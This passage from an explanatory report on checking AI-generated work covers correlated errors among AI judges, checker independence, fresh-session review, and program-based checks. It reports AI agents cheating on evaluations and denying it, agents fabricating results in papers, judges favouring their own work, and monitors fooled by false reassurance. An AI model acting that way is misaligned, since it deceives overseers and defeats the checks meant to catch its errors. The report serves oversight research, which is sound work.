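The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the vote would have been right on about 94% if the judges had the same individual error rates but their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the result only to 72.2%. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points below its best member.

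Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29. Independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong, with an expected error rate of about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong answer. Agreement was still some evidence of correctness, because accuracy fell to 63.1% on the items where at least one judge dissented.

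Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike, which reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since people disagree about many of the sentences. But this disagreement can't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers with fixed labels.

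Kohli also checked whether the judges struggle with the same items as people. Grouping the items by how much the annotators disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee, who define an item's "difficulty" as the share of a given population that fails on it, so an item can be easy for people and hard for most AI models.

### The same pattern across hundreds of models

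*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong.

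Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. This measure also differs from Kohli's φ because it shows how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. A more worrying result is that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the models' developer and, on the larger leaderboard, for their architecture and size.

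A checker can share mistakes with the generator as well as with other checkers. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, marking other models' answers right when they matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They also underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers differed. The overrating was particularly strong for models from the judge's own company or family.

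Later models, and even models of a different kind, show the same overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary AI judges, which can reason in text, with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. When ordinary judges assessed the items on which a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated its answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

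Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that accepts Jev's confident verdicts and passes the uncertain ones to an ordinary judge. Even when they chose the confidence threshold after seeing the answers, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The ordinary judge could help only where it was right and Jev was wrong, and there were few such cases. Scoring habits may explain part of the overlap in their errors. On most of the rating tasks, Jev and the ordinary judges all gave lower scores than the human raters, which could mean that the raters followed unwritten conventions.

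### What correlation does to the missed errors

To see what a given correlation costs, start with two checkers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula equivalent to

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where φ is now the correlation between their misses. For two checkers that each miss 30% of errors, with Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, this gives

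0.09 + 0.39 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17.

If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both will miss about 17% of errors, nearly twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent. In a report with 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, one checker would miss 15 errors. Adding the second would leave 8 or 9, compared with 4 or 5 if their misses were independent. When the first checker misses an error, the second has a 57% chance of missing it too. The 0.39 correlation comes from a different task, so it needs to be measured for any real pair of checkers.

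The formula has two terms, and a lower correlation reduces only one of them. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors and have a correlation of 0.36. Together they miss 9.8%. Replacing one with a checker that has a correlation of only 0.26 but misses 25% of errors lowers that only to 9.5%, because the new checker's lower accuracy almost cancels out the benefit of its lower correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged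 from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the average effect of choosing a different family was small compared with the differences between pairs.

All these measurements require an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a partial test that doesn't need one. It presents both models with two opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers. The errors it missed included cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Without an answer key, these cases look the same as both models being right.

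### Why voting did more for the programs than for the judges

Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is useful despite shared faults, but Kohli concludes that adding judges is close to worthless. They disagree partly because the headline result for the programs compares the average group with the average single program, while the one for the judges compares the panel with its best member. The next table shows both comparisons for both experiments.

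| | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 programs, voting in threes | 387 failures per million inputs | 131 failures per million inputs | No failures |
| 9 AI judges, voting together | Wrong on 32.5% of items | Wrong on 28.0% of items | Wrong on 28.2% of items |

In both cases, the vote did better than the average member but not clearly better than the best one. Voting removed 66% of the average program's failures and only 14% of the average judge's errors.

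Neither experiment tested the reason for this difference, but Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests one. A majority vote corrects a mistake that a minority of voters make but reinforces one that most of them make. The circle fault was in 18 of the 48 programs, or 37.5%. At that rate, the model predicts that 32% of three-program votes will fail on the affected inputs, and 31% of the actual groups of three failed. One program caused most of the other failures, so nearly all the mistakes were ones that only a minority of programs made. On more than a quarter of the items, a majority of the judges were wrong, and adding judges with the same tendencies would only make the vote more likely to be wrong on those items.

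If this explanation is right, the benefit of voting among programs depends on which mistakes happen to be common. If 60% of the programs had contained the circle fault instead of 37.5%, voting in threes would have raised the failure rate on those inputs from 60% to about 65%.

Other differences between the experiments may matter too. The programs had to pass 200 tests before they could vote, which excluded any that failed often, while Kohli's judges were not screened this way. The programs also solved geometry problems, which have exact answers, whereas the judges had to match the majority view of 100 people on sentences those people often disagreed about. Screening the judges first, or giving them tasks that have exact answers but produce the same error rate, could separate these explanations.

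The comparison with the best member is also hard to use in practice, because a team needs an answer key to find the best judge or to learn that 27 of the programs never fail. Without one, a team that relies on a single checker might pick the worst. Voting offers some protection. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419, even with that program in it.

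## Separating the checker from the system that did the work

A checker that shares the generator's mistakes will pass them, so the usual remedy is to keep the two as separate as possible. Engineers call this practice independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification tests whether a product meets its requirements, and validation tests whether it meets the customer's needs. IEEE 1012 is a standard for this work, published by the professional body IEEE (2005). NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* explains the three kinds of independence that IEEE distinguishes, and the last column of the table applies each kind to an AI checker.

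| Kind of independence | In engineering | When the checker is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People outside the development team use their own expertise to assess the product | The checker works from the specification and the evidence, outside the session that produced the work, and preferably runs on a different model |
| Managerial | A separate organization chooses what to examine, how and when | The generator can't choose the items, write the checker's instructions or edit its findings |
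| Financial | The budget belongs to an organization other than the developer | The team that wants the work approved can't shrink the check, and a pass earns neither model a reward |

Managerial independence is easy to lose by accident. For example, a coding agent can start a second AI session to review its new code. The second session may review well, but the coding agent writes its instructions, chooses what it sees and decides which findings to mention. A program outside the coding agent's control should do those jobs instead.

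Financial independence is harder to apply to AI models because they have no salary, but somebody still pays for the checking and can cut it. A 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's software, published by the National Academies Press, warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce verification when they should be extending it. NASA funds its verification programme from a directorate outside the projects, although projects can also pay for services themselves. NASA's *SWE-141* makes independent verification compulsory for the agency's top category of projects and for some in the next, and NASA requires central approval before a project narrows the scope of that verification. For the models themselves, the counterpart to a financial interest is the reward that shaped each one in training. This matters most when the generator's training used the check itself.

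### A fresh session

The simplest way to separate the checker from the system that did the work is to give the finished work to the same model in a new session. A session is the text the model can see, including its instructions, the conversation so far and its own earlier output.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how the old session affects a model's judgement. Ten models rated code changes and computer actions in formats that included a new session, where the work arrived as material from a user, and a continued one, where it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, followed by a request to rate it. Models tended to rate the same work as more correct and less risky when it appeared as their own reply. In one setting, where the code contained a security flaw, the monitoring model was five times as likely to approve it in that format.

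For code correctness, a randomly chosen working patch had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one when the model rated patches in a new session. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated its earlier reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings for failing patches, which are the ones a checker needs to catch. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help.

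A new session works even when the model is told that it wrote the code. When Khullar and colleagues told models this in a new session, average ratings typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. Models were lenient when the work appeared in the conversation as their own output, and in the coding tests they were most lenient when they really had written it. Testing a checker on stored examples can therefore miss the problem. On patches by another model, the same-session formats also scored 0.99.

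*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and separate sessions then planted five errors in each. On average, a review in the original session found 28.3% of the errors, and a review in a fresh session found 27.1%. The fresh reviews had better precision, so they scored slightly higher on F1, which combines precision and recall (28.6% against 27.1%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

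An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, based on only the first of three runs. While correcting this, Song also excluded one same-session run because its records might not be unedited model output. The advantage would still be statistically significant with that run included, so the conclusion depends on the decision to exclude it. After the correction, a second review in the same session still scored significantly worse than a fresh review, at only 21.7%. Repeating the request in the same conversation mostly added mistaken findings.

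The two studies may disagree because they used different errors. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model judged its own work, whereas Song's reviewers looked for errors that other sessions had planted afterwards. A model may be less likely to overlook a mistake that was never part of its own reasoning, so Song's experiment may understate the benefit of a new session. Song's fresh reviewers also lacked the original request, which the same-session reviewers had. Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, not long working sessions. Starting a new session takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the gain is small.

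Models also don't always defend their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters. The study collected 85 drafts that broke a requirement, each with an edit that the program confirmed would fix it. The model that wrote the draft, working in its original session, rejected the edit 15.3% of the time, while a different model in a new session rejected it 20.4% of the time. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study found no sign that models resist corrections to their own drafts.

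This result may not generalize. The four models were mid-tier, and the outside models differed in strictness, rejecting between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits. The task was also easier than checking, because somebody else had already found the fault and proposed a repair. A model that accepts a correction to its work might not have noticed the fault on its own.

### A different model

Reviewing the work in a fresh session removes the earlier conversation but leaves the model's knowledge and habits unchanged. Using a different model changes those as well, though it may also make the reviewer better or worse.

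Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. The most useful comparison is between approaches with two reviews each, because any second review is likely to find something new. All the reviewers in the table saw only the finished work.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
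| One fresh session of Opus and one of GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two sessions of GPT-5.4, on the 29 pieces with complete records | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One session of each model, on the same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat the two Opus reviews. It did not significantly beat the two GPT-5.4 reviews, so much of the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. Song's design can't separate these explanations, because Opus wrote all the work and the outside models differed in ability.

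The headline figures come from the first run, in which Opus did unusually well. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Opus pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair beat the best Opus pair, so the advantage over a second Opus review is fairly convincing for this set of work. The scores are less certain, because a program matched findings to planted errors partly by comparing keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

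Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, offered no such benefit. Its F1 score was 24.0%, below the 27.1% for Opus reviewing in its original session. The best reviewer also depended on the material. Fresh Opus sessions scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but lower on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%).

Outside models also make mistakes. About 9% of the findings that matched no planted error seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly claims that some tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer older than the generator may keep "correcting" accurate statements about recent products, so it needs access to current documentation.

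In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared many more pairings, using open-weight models on nine sets of problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured how much a checker helps as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a generator gets 60% of answers right and 75% of those the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

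Checking helped least when models judged their own answers, more when they judged those of related models, and most when they judged those of unrelated models. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This design controls for differences in ability better than Song's does, because each checker judged both its own and other models' answers. But a strong model's own answers still leave less room for improvement than weaker models' answers do, and that alone would raise the gains from checking others.

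The benefit of self-checking may also be shrinking because newer models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suggest that a second check by the same model will therefore find little.

Self-preference is more of a problem for subjective judgements. In Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues' *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same 157 comparisons between their own coding sessions. In 18% of the comparisons each judge favoured its own family, and in 5% each favoured the other's. Half of the net difference came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with. The counts for following instructions were almost even, three against two. Both judges picked GPT-5.5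 as the overall winner. A precise specification may therefore reduce self-preference as well as disagreement about what counts as an error.

### Withholding information

A reviewer who reads the generator's explanation before looking at the work may simply follow its reasoning. Withholding the explanation prevents this, but a reviewer who sees too little can't check the work.

In Song's experiment, withholding the original request made little difference. The F1 score fell by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two Gemini models. Song did not test these changes for significance, and the 3.0-point rise shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. There is also a good reason to supply the request, or at least the specification, because without it a reviewer can't tell that a required part is missing.

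Withholding the underlying evidence from the checker is more dangerous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers scored those by Claude Code slightly above the average human submission to a major conference. Other AI reviewers, which could also read the code and logs, gave lower average scores. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Access to the files may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewers were also different.

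The human inspection gives a more direct reason to supply the files. People found results that did not match the experiment's output in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Even a careful reviewer could not detect such a mismatch from the paper alone.

Some evidence reassures the reviewer without supporting the claim. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied this with AI models that looked for security flaws in code. Each model judged both flawed functions and their repaired versions, with notes that appeared to come from an analysis program. Some notes were true, but others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that a check in the repaired code was absent. The study covered 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations.

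False reassurance lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models often responded to an alarm by looking for the check that was reportedly missing and finding it, but they were much less likely to question a reassuring note. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

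Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably solve the problem. The best instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. Liu and Gao had more success when a separate call to the model checked each note against the code and the reviewer then saw which notes had failed. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring and did not reduce it when they were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

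The notes in this study came from a supposed tool, but a generator's own remarks, such as "all tests pass" or "I verified the figures", are the same kind of reassurance, so it seems sensible to treat them the same way. The checker should start with the specification, the work and the raw evidence, without seeing the generator's explanation, its stated confidence or any earlier verdicts. Once the checker has recorded its findings, it can examine the generator's claims one at a time.

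### Work optimised to pass a check

A check stops being independent evidence once somebody uses it to choose or train the generator's output. The simplest case is an agent that keeps revising its work until the check passes. Suppose the agent can't solve a task, and each wrong attempt has a chance *q* of getting past the check. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

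1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.3, this is 30% for one attempt, 83% for five and 97% for ten. A reader who sees only the final version after ten attempts will almost always see a pass, even though the agent never solved the task.

Retrying can still improve the work, because correct attempts pass more often than wrong ones. But the same check can no longer measure how good the result is. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the absence of a flag cut the odds of error to a third. If the generator revises every claim until the flag disappears, every remaining claim is unflagged, whether right or wrong, so the absence of a flag no longer helps tell them apart.

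Training can have the same effect on everything a generator produces. In an invented example, 80% of a generator's answers are correct, and the check passes 90% of those. Another 18% contain ordinary errors, and the check passes 10% of these. The last 2% contain errors that the check always misses. After each round of training, the generator produces each kind of answer in the same proportion as it appeared among the answers that passed.

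| Rounds of training | Answers that pass | Answers that are wrong | Errors that the check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 20% | 81% |
| 1 | 88% | 5.0% | 43% |
| 2 | 90% | 3.3% | 7% |
| 10 | 91% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 20 | 92% | 17% | 0% |

The pass rate keeps rising, while the error rate falls and then climbs again, because the hidden errors always pass and correct answers sometimes fail. If the check never rejected correct work, the error rate would settle at about 2.4%, but the check would still catch none of the remaining errors. Either way, the 81% recall measured before training doesn't apply to the trained generator. Real training is more complicated, and developers can change the check along the way. The problem disappears only if the check never passes wrong work.

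This example doesn't require any intention to deceive, but current models do sometimes pass a test without doing the task, and how often they do so varies widely. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest and highest rates, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to test for cheating, so these are not rates for everyday work, but they show that passing the same test can be much stronger evidence that the task was done for one generator than for another.

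Asking the system that did the work whether it cheated is a poor way to check. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and most did not admit it when asked.

The institute's own report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, describes cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a task or its environment can appear to have an ability it has not shown, so even a pass on a difficult test may be weak evidence of that ability.

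When a piece of work fails a check, the reviewer usually can't tell from that piece alone whether the model was unable to do better or simply didn't. For most users, this matters less than the quality of the work, which a checker can judge against the specification either way. But the uncertainty is a good reason not to accept the model's explanation that a task was impossible.

A practical solution is to keep two sets of checks. The generator can see the working checks and retry against them any number of times. It cannot access the final check, which nobody uses for training or for choosing between attempts. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. If the generator receives the findings of a final check and revises the work, that check becomes a working check for those items, and the revised version needs a new final check. The record should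 include the number of attempts, because a pass on the first attempt is better evidence than a pass on the tenth.

Keeping the final check away from the model is not enough if the developer has already trained the model against a similar check. A buyer often can't find out which tests or AI judges the developer used in training. Tests that the buyer writes from its own recent work are less likely than published tests to resemble them.

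### Grading independence

Readers learn very little from hearing that a checker is "independent", because a checker can be separate from the system in several ways. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. The scheme was written for audits of AI agents, but it also suits checking an agent's work.

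| Grade | Who controls the checker | What the checker shares with the generator | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The generator or the people who operate it | The same model, tools and hosting | The generator |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the company that provides the model |
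| 2 | An outside organization that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before they enter the log |
| 3 | An outside body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component and no route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it runs the same model as the generator and relies on the generator's own account. If a company won't disclose which models and tools it uses, the middle scale can't go above 1, because the auditor can't assume that unknown components are different.

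The scheme exposes gaps that a general claim of independence would hide. For example, a company might have a real internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. This arrangement gets grades of 1, 0 and 1, and so 0 overall. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, in two of the four fault classes, it finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, and in the other two it finds and reports none. An outside firm that uses a different vendor's model, a rule-based program and tamper-evident records finds and reports at least 77.3% in every class.

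Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from values they chose, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found. Other plausible values move the 5.9% to anywhere between 2.0% and 15.7%. If the rule-based program helps only with the faults it was written to detect, the 77.3% falls to 45.8%. The gap between the two arrangements stays large under these changes, but nobody has yet tested it on real audits.

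The overall grade can also put arrangements in the wrong order. An internal team with a fully separate model and secure records gets grades of 1, 3 and 3, and so 1 overall. In the same modelling, it finds and reports at least 51.6% of missed faults in every class, more than the 45.8% for an arrangement that gets 2 on every scale and 2 overall. This can happen because a step on one scale is not worth the same as a step on another. A report should therefore give all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander require.

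Even the top grade shows only who controls the checker, what it shares with the generator and who could have tampered with the evidence, provided that the disclosures are true. It doesn't show the checker's recall, its false-alarm rate or whether the specification was right. Two checkers that share no components can also miss the same error because it is hard to find, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

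Secure evidence can also be incomplete. If a program stops reading a file at a size limit and then signs a record of what it read, the signature is valid but covers only part of the file. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to show whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. They also want the report to include the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates wherever someone has measured them. Measuring these rates requires testing the auditor on work whose errors are already known.

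## Checks that a program can settle

An ordinary program can be more independent of the generator than any second AI model. It shares no training with the generator, and persuasive explanations don't affect it. But it checks only what somebody wrote it to check, and if the generator wrote the check, the work and the check may contain the same misunderstanding.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
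|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Code, an input and the expected output | Pass or fail on that input | Faults on other inputs, and mistakes in the expected output |
| Recalculation | The data, a second implementation, the reported result and a tolerance | Match or mismatch | Wrong data, mistakes in both implementations, and differences within the tolerance |
| Quotation matching | The quotation and the text of its source | Whether the words occur in the source | Whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the source is right |
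| Number tracing | Each reported number, with the file and passage it came from | Whether the passage exists and contains the number | A number that is also wrong in the file |
| Proof checking | A statement and its proof, both in a formal language | Whether the proof establishes the statement | Whether the statement means what the reader thinks it means |

### Tests and recalculation

Passing a test shows only that a program works on one input. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python functions, and 1,020 of them passed the tests that the model had seen. But 110 of those (11%) failed a larger set of tests that the model had not seen.

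Testers can cover more inputs by checking properties of the output instead of an exact value. If a function sorts lists, its output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. A program can check both properties on a million random lists without anyone working out the right answers. The properties have to be complete, though, because a function that always returns an empty list would pass if the program checked only the order.

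Recalculation compares a reported result with a newly calculated one. The simplest version reruns the generator's own code, which exposes copying errors but not mistakes in the code. A second implementation, written from the specification, can expose both, unless its programmer makes the same mistake, as many did with the circle in the missile-launch programs.

The comparison also needs a tolerance, because computers round numbers. Dong reran scientific programs and used `allclose`, a function in the NumPy library, to compare their output with reports. By default it accepts any difference below 0.00000001, however small the numbers are. If the correct value is 0.000000000002 and the report has a value a thousand times larger, `allclose` still counts them as a match. The comparison missed four planted faults for this reason. It is safer to base the tolerance on the size of the quantity and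 the precision the reader needs.

### Quotations and numbers

To check a quotation, a program searches for its exact words in the source. It should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and the style of quotation marks, which often change when software extracts text from a document. A looser match may accept a quotation that leaves out a "not".

Even an exact match shows only that the words appear in the source, so a reader still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. Suppose the bicycle report quotes a newspaper as calling the scheme "the largest in the region", but the newspaper wrote that it "was the largest in the region until 2023". The quotation would pass the check even though the claim is false.

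Number tracing applies the same idea to the numbers in a report. In CrossAudit, the checking system that Dong studied, the generator must annotate every number in a scientific report with the file it came from and the exact passage. A program then opens the cited version of the file, looks for the passage and compares the number. A number without a source fails automatically, and no AI reviewer can overrule that. This works well because the generator can usually identify where it got a number, while a program searching for the source would often find the same digits somewhere irrelevant.

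A calculated figure, such as the "20%" in the bicycle report, may not appear in any file. Its annotation should give the formula and its inputs (here, the two totals), and a program should recalculate the figure.

### Reports that are consistent and wrong

Dong tested number tracing on 74 small scientific calculations. Each came with a program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report. Dong made one clean version of each and one with a planted fault. In 49 of the faulty versions the documents disagreed; for example, the report and the log had different values. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all had the same fabricated result, which was 5% off or a thousand times too large.

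An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Terra, also read each version four times, and Dong counted an item as flagged if the reviewer found a serious problem in any reading.

| | Program checks, including number tracing | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent fabrications flagged | 0 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Clean versions flagged | 0 of 74 | 12 of 74 |

The program checks also flagged all 49 inconsistent reports. The table omits the AI reviewer's score on those reports because the reviewer's instructions already included the program's findings.

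Number tracing missed every fabrication because each number matched its source, which was also wrong. The AI reviewer usually caught them by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report had 1,000. Of its 23 correct flags, 21 identified the real fault and two rested on wrong calculations.

Of the 12 flags on clean versions, 8 pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a unit label that contradicted the documentation. The other 4 were false alarms. Reading every flag on supposedly clean work, as Dong did, is the only way to tell the two apart.

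These results don't show that an AI reviewer can replace recalculation. The programs were short enough for a model to work through without running them, and Dong cautions that this may not be possible for larger ones. Where the code is available, rerunning it is a more direct way to catch a fabricated result.

### Faults in data

Dong's second experiment used 280 tables of physical measurements, each with 120 rows and a card that gave the meaning and unit of every column. Half the tables were clean, and the other half had one planted fault each. The seven kinds of fault included duplicated rows, swapped columns, values in the wrong unit and a −999 in place of a missing value. Before making any of the tables, Dong wrote a validator, a program that checks data against rules taken from the card.

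| | Faulty tables flagged | Clean tables flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | 92 of 140 (66%) | 0 of 140 |
| AI reviewer | 65 of 140 (46%) | 4 of 140 (3%) |
| Either | 112 of 140 (80%) | 4 of 140 (3%) |

The validator did better on every kind of fault that Dong had written it to find. The AI reviewer flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a few lines of code can detect. But it flagged 20 faulty tables that the validator missed, and in 18 of them it identified the planted fault, which was either mixed units or swapped columns. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. Dong had converted that one value to ångströms, a unit 100 times larger. A validator could catch this too, but only if someone thought to write a rule for it.

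The two checks missed the same tables only slightly more often than chance would predict. The validator missed 48 faulty tables and the AI reviewer missed 75. If their misses were unrelated, about 26 tables would have got past both, and 28 did. The correlation between their misses was about 0.07, compared with an average of 0.39 between Kohli's AI judges. The figure depends on the mixture of faults, which Dong chose, so it won't carry over to other data. But it suggests that a program and an AI model can complement each other better than two AI models do.

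Models are also unreliable at work that code does easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the same tables and flagged 67 of the 140 clean ones. In at least 48 of these, it reported something that the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows or a missing column.

### Work that carries its own evidence

Some answers take much less work to check than to find. Finding the factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but anyone with a computer can instantly multiply the proposed factors and see whether the product matches. This check works no matter how the generator found the factors.

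A program can check the counterexample that refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it changes volumes near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is a non-zero constant can be reversed everywhere, by another polynomial map.

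The counterexample, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced and credited largely to Anthropic's Claude Fable, is a map F with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two steps. The first is to calculate the determinant, which standard algebra software can do almost instantly. It is −2 everywhere, so F meets the conjecture's condition. The second is to find two points that F sends to the same place, since no map can reverse that. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term except the z in the first coordinate vanishes, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the coordinates are

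−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The two points land in the same place, and the conjecture is false. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), lands there too.

Terence Tao calls this an "extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. For a polynomial map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero. A general polynomial of the same degree as the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao's post gives the number of determinant coefficients as 1,299, but the formula printed next to it comes to 1,329. The error doesn't affect the counterexample, and a program that recalculated the formula would have caught it.

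Evidence of this kind settles only the specific claim it addresses. The example refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open. A single example can also prove that something exists, but not that nothing does. A traveller can confirm that a 200-euro fare exists by looking at it, but has to search all the fares to confirm that none is cheaper.

Whoever sets the task can often ask for checkable evidence. A generator that reports a bug can supply an input that triggers it, and one that reports a contradiction between two records can supply both records. A program or a person can then confirm the problem without repeating the search.

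### What people still read when a computer checks a proof

A formal proof provides checkable evidence for claims about infinitely many cases. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs in a proof assistant. The most popular one, Lean, has a small program called the kernel that checks every step.

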